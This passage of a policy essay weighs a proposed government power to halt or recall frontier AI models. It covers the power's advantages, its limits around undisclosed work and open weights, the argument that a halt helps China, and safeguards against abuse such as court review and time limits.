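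A power to halt has a large advantage over the other proposals because it acts on the AI system, so officials could use it against a careful or a reckless company without deciding what the chief executive believes. It also covers a danger that critics of EA risk-taking and critics of Anthropic's race both describe, that a leader will go ahead when others would stop. It wouldn't help if a company refused to serve the military, since the government can't obtain a service by shutting it down.

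The power also has practical limits. Officials can't halt work they don't know about, or recall a model whose weights anyone can download. Even OpenAI's directors, inside the company, complained of not being informed. Opponents will argue that a halt helps China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slower American development would slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have weaker ones to copy or steal. This is plausible while China is behind, but it would stop being true if Chinese labs caught up.

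The greatest risk is abuse. In June 2026, Lutnick used an export law to cut off worldwide access to Anthropic's two best models within hours, showing how abuse could happen. The government already has a crude way to pause models, so the main reason for a new law would be to set conditions on its use. Even after losing access to those models, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. A law could, for instance, let the secretary stop a model for two weeks and require a judge's approval for anything longer. Officials would then have to present evidence about the model and could not rely on a chief executive's membership in a movement.
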